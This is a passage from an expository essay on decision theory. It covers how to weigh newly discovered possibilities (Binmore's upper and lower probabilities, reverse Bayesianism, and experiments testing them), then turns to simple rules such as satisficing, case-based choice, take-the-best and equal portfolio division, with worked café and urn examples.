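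Gilboa and colleagues describe two ways to compromise. The official can keep to the usual practice unless there is good reason to change it, which means giving up the axiom that a person can rank any two acts. Or the official can choose the act whose worst result is least bad, which can violate the sure-thing principle. They admit that neither is perfectly rational. They think there may be no perfectly rational choice, and that the useful question is which choice is more rational than the others.

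A Bayesian will answer that the official has to do something, that whatever the official does will fit some set of probabilities, and that it is therefore better to choose those probabilities openly. This reply is fair for a single decision but weaker for a series of decisions, because a cautious person's choices may not fit any single set of probabilities. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave an example in which an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they put the chance of blue below one third. The same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests that they put it above one third.

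There is some doubt about what these choices show. Binmore reports that he and two colleagues found very little of this caution in a small-world setting, and that two other groups had similar results. The result seems to depend on convincing people that the experimenter is not secretly controlling the draw. In another experiment, just asking people whether they trusted the experimenter made them more cautious. Some people who break the axioms may therefore be reacting sensibly to a possibility the experimenter did not list, such as a rigged draw.

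Gilboa and colleagues think the axioms are more compelling in Ellsberg's three-colour urn than in most real decisions. The urn has three states, one for each colour, and eight possible bets, all easy to imagine. After the draw, everyone can see which state was true. Ellsberg's other example has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 balls in unknown proportions. A person picks an urn and a colour, so only four bets are on offer. But to apply Savage's axioms, one has to define each state by what both urns would produce, which gives four states and sixteen possible acts, most of which are not on offer. The person draws from only one urn, so they never find out which state was true.

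Most important decisions are like this. A president who goes to war will never learn what peace would have brought, and someone who opens a business in one industry will never know how they would have done in another. To use Savage's theory, they must imagine states that specify the results of every option, and must rank a huge number of acts they could never perform. Gilboa and colleagues find it reasonable to satisfy the axioms when the states are given in the problem, as the colours of the balls are. They also think that, when an analyst has had to construct the states, it can be more rational to break an axiom than to invent a prior and take it seriously.

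## How can a possibility nobody had considered be weighed once it comes to light?

Bayes' rule shortens a list of possibilities. If the cook inspects an egg and finds it sound, the rotten-egg state drops out, and the remaining states share its probability. But Bayes' rule doesn't cover how to add a possibility to the list, as the cook must after first hearing about salmonella. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, sort such discoveries by what is new. It may be an act, such as modern fracking, which drillers developed in the late 1990s; a consequence, such as AIDS, which doctors identified in the early 1980s; or a link between a known act and a known consequence, such as American football and brain disease.

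Economists have two main proposals for assigning probabilities after a discovery. Ken Binmore leaves the old probabilities alone and gives each new event a range of probabilities. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø reduce the old probabilities in proportion to make room for the new event. Both proposals change the list of states partway through, and there is a mathematical reason to do so.

### Why one fixed list cannot describe unawareness

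Economists usually describe a person's knowledge with a single list of states. A person knows that something is true if it is true in every state they consider possible. In 1998, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini asked whether such a list could also describe a person who is unaware of something. They started from three assumptions about the word "unaware":

- Someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that they don't know.
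- Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular event.
- Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the cook is unaware of salmonella, and call this fact U. By the third assumption, the cook is unaware of U. By the first, the cook doesn't know that they don't know U. By the second, the cook can never know U, so "the cook doesn't know U" is true in every state. In the standard model, people know whatever is true in every state, so the cook does know that they don't know U. This contradiction means that nobody in the model can be unaware of anything.

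If a model drops the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, but still assumes that they know everything that follows from what they know, then a person who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all. Chakravarty and colleagues cite this result for the claim that Savage's model has no place for unawareness. A modeller therefore needs one list of possibilities for before the discovery, another for after it, and a rule connecting the two.

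### Old events keep their probabilities

Binmore sets out his rule in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016). His example is a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table in Monte Carlo. Everyone is betting on low numbers (1 to 18) or high numbers (19 to 36). The croupier announces various things, but she hears chips change hands only after "low" or "high", so she ignores the rest. In time she gives low and high a probability of one half each. When a new player starts betting on odd and even, the anthropologist realises that a distinction she had ignored matters.

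She still has good reason to give "low" and "high" a probability of 1/2 each. Binmore calls these events measured. "Odd" is unmeasured because her old beliefs include no probability for it, though they limit what that probability can be. The lower probability of an unmeasured event is the probability of the largest measured event inside it. The upper probability is that of the smallest measured event that contains it. "Odd and low" lies inside "low", and the only measured event inside it is the impossible one, so its range is 0 to 1/2. "Odd" overlaps both "low" and "high" but contains neither, so its range is 0 to 1.

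The same method works for one version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. "Red" has probability 1/3 and "not red" has probability 2/3. The only measured event inside "white" is the impossible one, so the lower probability of white is 0. The smallest measured event that contains "white" is "not red", so the upper probability of white is 2/3.

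The width of the range depends on what the person already believed. Suppose the cook had always thought that one customer in a thousand falls ill after eating an omelette, without considering why. Falling ill from salmonella in the egg is one way of falling ill, so its upper probability is 0.1%. A cook who had never thought about customers falling ill would have no such limit, and the range could run from 0 to nearly 1.

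### From a range to a single number

To choose between bets, a person needs a way to compare these ranges. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 to take a weighted average. Let α be the weight on the upper probability:

value of a bet on E = (1 − α) × lower probability + α × upper probability

The bet pays the best possible outcome (utility 1) if E happens and the worst (utility 0) if it doesn't. The table shows the results for the urn, along with those for the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the lower and upper probabilities.

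| Bet on | Lower | Upper | Equal weights (α = 1/2) | Unequal weights (α = 1/4) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| White | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Not white | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.58 |
| Not red | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With a weight of 1/4 on the upper probability, a person would rather bet on red than on white, and on "not red" than on "not white". Ellsberg predicted these cautious choices, and economists often explain them this way. With equal weights, the person is indifferent in both cases.

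Binmore thinks that only equal weights on the lower and upper probabilities are rational here. One of his arguments uses a weighted coin, but a fair coin can show the idea. Suppose you win if the coin lands heads and the ball is white, or if it lands tails and the ball is not white. Whatever colour the ball is, you have an even chance of winning, so the bet should be worth 1/2. Its lower probability is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and its upper probability is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6. Equal weights give 1/2, but a weight of 1/4 on the upper probability gives only 1/3.

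Binmore says this requirement seems inevitable if white has a definite probability that the person doesn't know. But he also wants his theory to cover events that have no probability, for which the requirement is easier to reject.

His other argument concerns prizes between the best and the worst. He replaces expected utility with what he calls expectant utility. To calculate it, one swaps each prize for a lottery ticket whose chance of winning the best outcome equals the prize's utility, works out how likely each combination of winning colours is, multiplies each probability by the value of a bet on that combination, and adds up the results. If the prize is worth 0.5 whichever ball comes out, each colour wins or loses with an even chance, which makes eight equally likely combinations. The total is 0.5 with equal weights but about 0.42 with a weight of 1/4 on the upper probability, so a person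 using that weight would undervalue a prize they were certain to get. Binmore wants bets that depend only on the old events to keep their old values, and he shows for the casino that only equal weights achieve this.

In the three-colour urn, equal weights give black and white 1/3 each, as the principle of insufficient reason would. If the 20 other balls may be black, white or green, that principle would lower white to 2/9, although nobody has learned anything about white balls. Binmore's method leaves white at 1/3, so it avoids the objection that the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Oddly, though, "black or white" also has a range of 0 to 2/3 and a value of 1/3, so a bet that wins on two colours is worth no more than a bet on one of them. In Binmore's more extreme case, if the Martian learns that the wheel has 36 numbers, each number gets a range of 0 to 1/2 and a value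 of 1/4, and the 36 values add up to 9.

Binmore accepts this because he intends expectant utility to be temporary. A person uses it after a surprise, until they have enough experience to build a new small world, where ordinary probabilities can return. He warns that they may never get that far. Until then, they also have to keep to one description of the possibilities, because Binmore drops Savage's assumption that merging two events that lead to the same prize changes nothing. He drops it because someone who has just had a surprise may no longer be sure what the prizes are worth either.

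In his 2017 paper, Binmore calls the geometric mean more attractive. It is cautious, because it is never higher than the ordinary average, and it lets people update upper and lower probabilities by Bayes' rule. But it is zero whenever the lower probability is zero. A person using it would pay nothing for a bet on white alone or black alone, yet would value a bet on "black or white" at 2/3. They would also value the coin bet at 0.37 instead of 1/2.

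When someone notices a distinction within an event they already had a probability for, each new part has a lower probability of zero. The geometric mean of its lower and upper probabilities is then also zero, so a café owner who uses that mean and has just heard of salmonella would pay nothing for insurance against it.

In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore also applies the idea to game theory. A player using a mixed strategy chooses a move with a device whose probabilities are known, such as a coin or a die. Binmore extends this to "muddled" strategies, in which the move depends on something that has only an upper and a lower probability, so even an opponent who knows the strategy can't put a single probability on the move.

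### Sets of priors

Most economists who want to relax Savage's theory keep his list of states and give up the single prior. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) use the example of a couple, John and Lisa, who are thinking about insurance against heart disease. Both are 70 and smoke, and they have the same cholesterol and blood pressure. When they enter these facts into five online risk calculators, John's ten-year risk comes out at 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%, and Lisa's ranges from 11% to 27%. Gilboa and Marinacci think it would be more rational for the couple to admit that they don't know the probability than to pick one of these numbers and stick to it.

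John and Lisa could instead keep the whole set of numbers. The best-known rule for doing so is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis in 1989. A person calculates the expected utility of each act under every prior in the set, then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Suppose heart disease would cost either of them $10,000, full insurance costs $4,000, and only money matters. John's worst expected loss without insurance is 0.53 × $10,000 = $5,300, so he should buy the policy. Lisa's is $2,700, so she should not. If John had used only the lowest probability in his set, his expected loss would have been $2,500 and he would have turned the policy down.

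For simple bets on Ellsberg's urn, maxmin gives the same values as the Hurwicz average with all the weight on the lower probability. A bet on white is worth 0 and a bet on "not white" is worth 1/3, so maxmin also produces the choices that Ellsberg predicted.

Binmore objects to the assumption behind sets of priors, which is that Alice would have one correct prior if she were fully informed and is only unsure which it is. If the world is too large for her to finish making her judgements consistent, she has no reason to expect the unfinished work to leave her with a neat set of candidate priors rather than something much messier.

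Binmore supports this by using a result from geometry to show that an event may be impossible to measure, which is worse than having an unknown probability. The mathematician Felix Hausdorff showed that, apart from a few exceptional points, the surface of a sphere can be divided into three parts, each of which can be rotated to fit exactly onto either of the others, and also onto the other two combined. If rotation doesn't change an event's probability, each part should have a probability of 1/3, but also the same probability as two parts together, which is 2/3. No probability satisfies both conditions, so a set of candidate probabilities would be empty. Hausdorff's parts are mathematical oddities, though, and Binmore doesn't show that everyday surprises are like them.

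Sets of priors have a simpler limitation here. Every prior in John's set covers the same two states, heart disease and no heart disease, so the set can represent his doubt about their probabilities but cannot add a third state he has not thought of.

### What people do with Ellsberg's urn

If only equal weights are rational, the cautious choices Ellsberg predicted are a mistake. Many experiments have found people making these choices. Binmore acknowledges that economists now treat this caution as an established fact about most people, but he doubts it is so widespread.

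In 2012, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point at which people become indifferent between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds. This is more informative than asking which of two bets someone prefers, because it shows how strong the preference is. Suppose a share r of the balls is red. The Hurwicz value of white is α × (1 − r), and a person is indifferent between red and white when this equals r, so α = r / (1 − r). Someone who is indifferent when a third of the balls are red has α = 1/2, which means equal weights. Indifference at a quarter gives α = 1/3, and indifference at a fifth gives α = 1/4.

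This experiment, mentioned earlier, found very little caution. The two other groups with similar results were Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) and Stahl (2014). Binmore thinks many of the experiments that did find caution had left people in something like a large world.

Binmore says that expected utility predicts choices reasonably well only if researchers also screen their participants, so he doesn't claim that this result vindicates the theory. Halevy (2007) excluded people who could not simplify a lottery whose prizes are lotteries, and Voorhoeve and colleagues (2016) excluded people whose answers changed with the wording of the question. Such screening probably favours the theory, because it removes people who have trouble with probabilities in general. The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that careful people in a transparent setting come close to equal weights. We can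 learn little from it about how people treat an event they have only just thought of, because participants in these experiments know all the colours from the start.

### Making room in proportion

The rule that Karni and Vierø proposed applies directly to newly discovered possibilities. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster objected that, in economic theory, even a complete account of a consumer's preferences among existing goods gave no information about their preferences once a new good appeared. Karni and Vierø reply that when a person's list of states grows, their attitude to risk stays fixed, as does their view of how likely the old events are relative to one another.

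Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive this from axioms about preferences, much as Savage derived probabilities. Suppose some customers have fallen ill. The cook gives a 60% chance that the fish was to blame and a 40% chance that the eggs were. Then a customer mentions a stomach virus that is going round, which the cook had not considered. If the cook gives the virus a 20% chance, that 20% comes from the old explanations in proportion:

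- Fish: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- Eggs: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- Virus: 0.20

The fish is still one and a half times as likely as the eggs. If the cook later rules out the virus, Bayes' rule divides the other two probabilities by 0.8 and restores the original 0.6 and 0.4. Adding the virus runs that calculation backwards, hence the name "reverse Bayesianism". The rule of keeping ratios fixed has to apply to specific explanations, not to their negations. "Fish" and "not fish" went from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.48 and 0.52, because "not fish" now includes the virus.

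Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe a case where the rule is clearly right. An urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, and you see someone pour in some red ones. However many they add, you are still as likely to draw a black marble as a white one, because all the original marbles are still there.

The proposals by Binmore and by Karni and Vierø are more similar than they seem when a discovery only divides an existing possibility. If the cook thinks an egg has an 80% chance of looking sound and then learns that some sound-looking eggs carry salmonella, both proposals keep that chance at 80%, but neither determines how to split it between safe and contaminated eggs. Binmore assigns the contaminated ones a range of 0 to 80% and provides a way to make decisions using that range, while Karni and Vierø leave the cook to choose a number.

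Binmore's approach and reverse Bayesianism differ when the new possibility lies outside the old list, as the virus did. Binmore assumes that the true list of states was always complete and that the person had only divided it too coarsely. In his approach, the old events keep their exact probabilities, so if those already add up to 1, no probability is left for anything outside them. Reverse Bayesianism shrinks the old probabilities to make room for the new possibility.

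### How much the new event should get

Nothing in the theory produces the 20% in the virus example. Karni and Vierø acknowledge, in a passage that Chakravarty and colleagues quote, that "our theory does not predict the probability of the new events". This is a large gap, since anyone who has just discovered a new hazard mainly wants to know how likely it is.

Chakravarty and colleagues show how to fill part of this gap. Suppose a café owner buys eggs from two farms, believing that farm A's eggs are always safe and that farm B's have a 10% chance of being contaminated. The owner then learns that farm A's eggs have a 20% chance of being contaminated too. Reverse Bayesianism determines the probabilities of the two old states. Both farms' eggs are safe with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and only farm B's are contaminated with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The remaining 0.20 covers two new states,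 one where only farm A's eggs are contaminated and one where both farms' are, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

If what happens at one farm has no bearing on the other, the owner can split the 0.20 in the same ratio of nine to one, which gives 0.18 and 0.02. Chakravarty and colleagues call this assumption act independence and prove that it completes the calculation for each type of discovery. The assumption would be wrong if both farms bought feed from the same mill. It seems reasonable in one of their examples, because whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has nothing to do with whether imported gas causes a fire. It fails in another, because a person's risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

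Even with act independence, the owner has to know the 20% figure for farm A. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the owner learns it as part of the discovery. This assumption is reasonable if the news comes from a laboratory with test results, but not if it is a rumour.

Later work has relaxed the original model in other ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old states as well as add new ones. Chakravarty and colleagues also describe a model by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2021) that combines growing awareness with sets of priors. In that model, an unexpected event can make a person unsure of the probabilities.

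### People who expect to be surprised

In the 2013 model, the cook does not suspect that any possibility is missing until the virus comes up. Most adults know that they may have overlooked something. In a 2014 draft of a paper published in 2017, Karni and Vierø model a person who expects to discover things they cannot yet imagine.

Becker and colleagues explain the model with an example from Chambers and Hayashi, in which a student chooses between two graduate schools. She can imagine later working at a research university or at a teaching college. With two schools and two possible results for each, she can describe four states. She also allows for "something else", which brings the total to nine. Later she realises that she might get a job in the private sector. She can now describe nine states, and there are sixteen in all, because "something else" remains on the list. The four original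 states keep their relative probabilities.

The model allows her probability for "something else" to rise or fall after the discovery. She may lower it from 10% to 5% because she thinks there is now one less thing to discover, or raise it to 20% because she wonders what else she has missed.

She also has to assign a utility to "something else", even though it may turn out not to exist. The builder's contract raised the same difficulty with catch-all states. Karni and Vierø avoid it by inferring the utility from her choices instead of treating it as a forecast. If she avoids a school because its graduates' careers are hard to predict, we can infer that she expects the unknown to be bad. The model can therefore describe a person's hopes and fears about the unknown, but it cannot help her decide whether they are reasonable.

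### When the old ratios should change

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism works in the restricted models its supporters use, but argue that it is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two of them are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You had not considered this, and it lowers the probability of an affair relative to that of a warm friendship. There seems to be nothing irrational about changing that ratio.

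In another of their examples, the new consideration only divides the old possibilities more finely. You are wondering whether tonight's film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that the film's language may be easy or difficult to follow. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would pick something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers.

Suppose you initially gave a thriller and a comedy a 50% chance each. You now think there is an 80% chance that the language is easy. If it is easy, you give a thriller a 70% chance, and if it is difficult, 30%. The chance of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the chances of a thriller and a comedy should have stayed equal.

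A defender of the rule could say that "thriller" means something different once you have thought about language, so the rule doesn't apply. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, since from your own point of view the question is the same as before. Another reply is that you already knew what the owner was like and should have drawn the conclusion earlier. They answer that you couldn't have, because you had not noticed that the difficulty of the language varied.

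The most interesting reply splits the change into two steps. You first become aware of the new possibility and keep the old ratios, and then you learn something and revise them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the revision. In the surprise party case, a defender could answer that hearing the suggestion from a friend is itself evidence, but in the cinema case nobody has told you anything. Even if the two-step account is acceptable, it makes the rule much less useful, because your final probabilities depend on the second step and reverse Bayesianism gives no guidance on that step.

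Binmore's argument against Bayes' rule also counts against reverse Bayesianism. Under either rule, the cook could not switch from blaming the fish to blaming the eggs after thinking the matter through, because the cook would have to keep a comparison made before understanding one of the two possibilities.

A weaker rule might survive, one that keeps the old ratios only on the assumption that the world is as you used to picture it. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this can work in general. A discovery can change how you think all your beliefs fit together, so there may be no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it leaves alone.

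### Testing the rule on people

Becker and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people follow reverse Bayesianism. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023) presents the detailed results.

In the first experiment, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. They did not know these numbers, and estimated the share of each type from the draws. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn with 15 balls, worth 15 tokens each for some students and 375 for others, and emptied it into the first. The students then gave new estimates. The true shares of the original two types fell from 40% and 60% to 32% and 48%, and the new balls made up the other 20%.

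The experimenters would have had to deceive participants to give them a complete surprise that also affected their pay, so they used two groups. They gave one group no warning, but the new balls did not immediately affect that group's earnings. They warned the other group that they might add new balls, and those balls affected its earnings immediately.

Across the four conditions, estimates fell by 7.5 to 10 percentage points for the 80-token balls and by 11 to 14 points for the 190-token balls. Reducing the true shares proportionally would lower them by 8 and 12 points. The average ratio between the two estimates hardly changed in any condition. However, in the condition with a warning and a valuable new ball, 61 students shifted the ratio in one direction and only 29 in the other, which is unlikely to be chance.

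Students also varied a lot around these averages. Of the 343 whose ratios the researchers compared, only 68 kept the ratio exactly constant, and the rest raised or lowered it. These errors mostly cancelled out, so the experiment supports reverse Bayesianism as a description of the group, but it is weaker evidence that individuals follow the rule.

Before the second urn appeared, about 95% of the students left no probability for a prize they had not seen. This included most of those who had been warned, although seeing only two values in 20 draws gave them some reason to think there were no others. After the surprise, 83% still left nothing for further unseen prizes. The warned students also asked for about 137 tokens to give up their bet on the original urn, compared with 110 for the others. Becker and colleagues take this to mean that hope outweighed fear, but caution that asking for a selling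 price tends to produce higher values when a bet is more uncertain.

The second experiment made new possibilities easier to expect. At Warwick Business School, 174 students drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, without knowing which colours to expect. After each draw they estimated the share of every colour seen so far and the chance of any other colour. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers again found no reliable change in the ratios between the earlier colours when a third or fourth colour appeared. About a third of the students still expected a new colour after 30 draws.

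But their beliefs were not fully consistent. When a new colour appeared, they gave it and any further colours a higher combined probability than they had just given to "any other colour". Becker and colleagues treat this as a known bias, in which people give a possibility more weight once someone describes it explicitly.

Both experiments test reverse Bayesianism where it is easiest to defend. Pouring new balls into an urn doesn't change the balls already there, and drawing a green marble is no evidence about the ratio of red to blue. Neither experiment includes a case like the surprise party, where the new possibility changes the meaning of what you have already seen.

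Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024), in *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, also studied discoveries after which people's old picture of the world might no longer hold. They again found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism when the new world contained parts of the old one. But when people knew that the whole regime might have changed, they eventually replaced their old picture with a completely different one, as Steele and Stefánsson would expect a reasonable person to do. People therefore have to judge what kind of surprise they have had before they can decide whether to keep their old probability ratios.

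## When do simple rules and past cases guide choice better than optimisation?

Ken Binmore's method and reverse Bayesianism both revise a list of states after a surprise and then assign probabilities to it again. A person can also choose without a list of states, by taking the first option that is good enough, doing what worked in similar situations, or relying on a single good clue. People often choose in these ways because they are short of time, but in some settings they do better than someone who weighs everything.

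### Stopping at the first option that is good enough

In 1955 Herbert Simon described a way of searching that he later called satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, the lowest result that would be satisfactory, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. The chooser raises the level if good options turn up easily and lowers it if they don't.

Suppose a café owner needs a new egg supplier and scores each farm out of 100 after a visit. The owner starts with an aspiration level of 80 and lowers it by 5 whenever a farm scores below it. The first farm scores 62, so the level drops to 75. The second scores 48, and the level drops to 70. The third scores 66, and the level drops to 65. The third farm's score is now above the level, so the owner signs a contract with it. The owner never listed the county's other farms or estimated how good they were.

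An owner who knew how farms' scores were spread and what each visit cost could calculate the best aspiration level. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each visit costs the equivalent of 2 points. If the best farm so far scores t, the expected gain from one more visit is (100 − t)² / 200. This equals the cost of the visit when t is 80, so the best level is 80. But if scores in this county only run from 0 to 70, the best level is about 53, and an owner who held out for 80 would never buy any eggs. An owner who doesn't know the range can guard against that mistake by lowering the level after each failure.

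In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing describes how some real organisations behave, but object that it gives no general account of how an agent with limited resources should work. They prefer bounded optimality, which means finding the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, and illustrate it with an automated mail-sorting facility. Bounded optimality avoids the regress of deciding how long to think about each decision, because the designer chooses the whole program beforehand. But to prove that a program is the best one, the designer still needs an exact description of the environment.

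Satisficing still requires judging the option at hand. An owner who has never heard of salmonella may score a contaminated farm 90 out of 100 and stop looking.

### Choosing by similar cases

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published their case-based decision theory in 1995. It replaces states with memories. Each memory, or case, consists of a problem, the act someone chose and the result. Faced with a new problem p, a person gives each act a the score

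U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which someone chose a. In each case, q is the old problem, r is the result, s(p, q) is how similar the old problem is to the new one, and u(r) is how far the result was above or below the person's aspiration level.

Suppose a customer asks the café to cater an outdoor lunch for 60 people. The owner remembers three relevant cases:

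| Past job | What the café did | Result (0 = just good enough) | Similarity to the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor party for 40 | cooked there | +8 | 0.4 |
| Street fair | cooked there | −6 | 0.7 |
| Office lunch for 60 | cooked beforehand | +3 | 0.5 |

Cooking there scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.7 × (−6) = −1.0, and cooking beforehand scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Hiring a food truck, which the café has never done, scores 0. The owner should therefore cook beforehand.

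At the street fair, the wind blew out the burners, a risk nobody at the café had thought of. The −6 still counts against cooking outdoors, even if the owner never finds out why the burners failed. To use Savage's theory, the owner would have had to include wind among the possible states beforehand.

An untried act scores zero, the aspiration level, so the method includes a form of satisficing. The owner will try a food truck only once the familiar acts score below zero. If cooking beforehand keeps going reasonably well, the owner may never discover that a truck would have been much better. The sum also favours acts with a long record. Ten results of +1 on identical jobs add up to 10, which beats a single result of +5. Dividing each act's score by the total similarity of its cases corrects for this.

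The hardest part is choosing the similarities. If the lunch is in a sheltered courtyard, the owner might lower the street fair's similarity to 0.2. Cooking at the lunch would then score 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.0 and become the better choice. But the owner has to know that shelter matters, and someone facing a new kind of problem may not know which features matter.

Some problems also have few useful precedents. Gilboa and Marinacci describe Mary, who is thinking of investing in a beach resort that will fail if global warming brings much more rain or a much higher sea level. There is only one globe, it has warmed only a few times before, and conditions now are different. They use the example to show how hard it is to assign a probability to such changes, but Mary would have much the same trouble judging how similar the earlier warmings are to this one.

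### Deciding by one good clue

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study what they call fast and frugal heuristics, rules that use little information and little calculation. One of the best known is take-the-best, which predicts which of two options will do better on some measure. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, illustrate it with a football match between Germany and England. The rule works like this:

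1. For each clue, such as league position, look at past matches in which it favoured one team. The share in which that team won is the clue's validity.
2. Rank the clues from most to least valid.
3. Look at the top clue. If it favours one team, choose that team and stop.
4. If it favours neither, go to the next clue. If no clue favours either team, guess.

For example, a clue that favoured the winner in three matches, the loser in one and neither team in a fifth has a validity of 3/4.

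Suppose league position is the most valid clue, followed by the result of the teams' last meeting, home advantage and recent goals. England and Germany are level in the league, Germany won the last meeting, and the other two clues favour England. Someone using take-the-best picks Germany without checking the last two clues. Someone using tallying, which means counting the clues for each team regardless of their validity, picks England by two clues to one.

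Linear regression, the standard statistical method for such predictions, gives each clue a weight based on all the data. Unlike take-the-best and tallying, it also adjusts for overlap between clues. For example, a team that has scored a lot of goals is probably high in the league, so goals scored and league position partly repeat the same information.

Parpart and colleagues compared take-the-best with regression on a set of 22 houses from earlier studies of heuristics. The task was to predict which of two houses had sold for more, using ten clues such as living space, age and number of bedrooms. Take-the-best predicted new pairs more accurately when the methods had learned from 20 pairs of houses, but regression was more accurate when they had learned from 100.

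### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians explain this reversal by dividing a prediction's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction, taken over many sets of data, would be from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions would change from one set to another. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome, which no method can remove.

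Suppose a café owner wants to predict how many omelettes customers will order each day. Demand on each weekday varies randomly around that weekday's average with a variance of 100, so a typical day is about 10 omelettes off. The averages for the seven weekdays typically differ from the overall average by 4 omelettes. The owner could predict each Monday from past Mondays, each Tuesday from past Tuesdays, and so on. Or the owner could ignore the weekday and use the average of all past days. The owner could also compromise and predict a number halfway between the two averages.

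| Prediction | Data | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday average | 4 weeks | 0 | 25.0 | 100 | 125.0 |
| Overall average | 4 weeks | 16 | 3.6 | 100 | 119.6 |
| Halfway between | 4 weeks | 4 | 8.9 | 100 | 112.9 |
| Weekday average | 20 weeks | 0 | 5.0 | 100 | 105.0 |
| Overall average | 20 weeks | 16 | 0.7 | 100 | 116.7 |
| Halfway between | 20 weeks | 4 | 1.8 | 100 | 105.8 |

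After four weeks, the owner has seen only four Mondays, so their average reflects chance as much as what Mondays are usually like. Ignoring the weekday adds a bias but removes most of the variance, so it gives better predictions. The weekday averages predict better after about five and a half weeks, and much better by twenty weeks.

Likewise, with the houses, regression has to estimate how ten clues combine, and with only 20 pairs it partly fits chance patterns in the data. Take-the-best has less to estimate. The simple rule's advantage therefore depends on how much data there is relative to the number of things to estimate, and on how much error its bias adds.

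### Dividing money equally

The best-known test of a simple rule against optimisation comes from finance. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets for the best balance of average return and variance. The investor has to estimate each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how closely it moves with the return on every other asset. For 25 assets, that is 350 estimates. The 1/N rule, which puts an equal share into each of N assets, requires none.

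DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 other models, including Markowitz's method and many attempts to improve it. Some combine the estimates with a Bayesian prior, some minimise variance without using expected returns, some rule out short selling (borrowing an asset to sell it, in effect holding a negative amount), and some mix several portfolios.

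The study used seven sets of monthly returns. Four covered sectors of the American stock market, American industries, the stock indexes of eight countries together with a world index, and three broad American portfolios. The other three were versions of a larger set of portfolios that group American companies by size and by the ratio of book value to market value.

An earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), describes the method in detail. Each month, they estimated the numbers a model needed from the previous 120 months of data, calculated its portfolio, and recorded how that portfolio did in the following month. They measured performance partly by the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. They also calculated the safe return that an investor would accept in place of the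 portfolio, and how much trading each model needed.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on any of these measures. The table gives some monthly Sharpe ratios from the draft. The "hindsight" column shows what Markowitz's method could have achieved if the investor had known the averages, variances and correlations of the whole period from the start.

| Dataset | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz in practice | Equal division |
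|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Country indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Size and book-to-market, with four factors | 0.54 | −0.003 | 0.18 |

Optimising offered the investor a large gain, but having to estimate the inputs more than cancelled it. DeMiguel and colleagues explain why with an example of two assets. Both have a true expected return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's formula puts 635% of the money into it and −535% into the other.

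An error of one percentage point in an estimated average return is small. If returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, a ten-year average has a standard error of 20 / √10 = 6.3 points. An investor would need 400 years of returns to reduce that to one point. In the industry data, the formula produced holdings as extreme as −3.8 million per cent.

How much data would be enough? If the investor has to estimate only the expected returns and already knows the variances and correlations, equal division does better on average when

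S*² − S₁² < N / M

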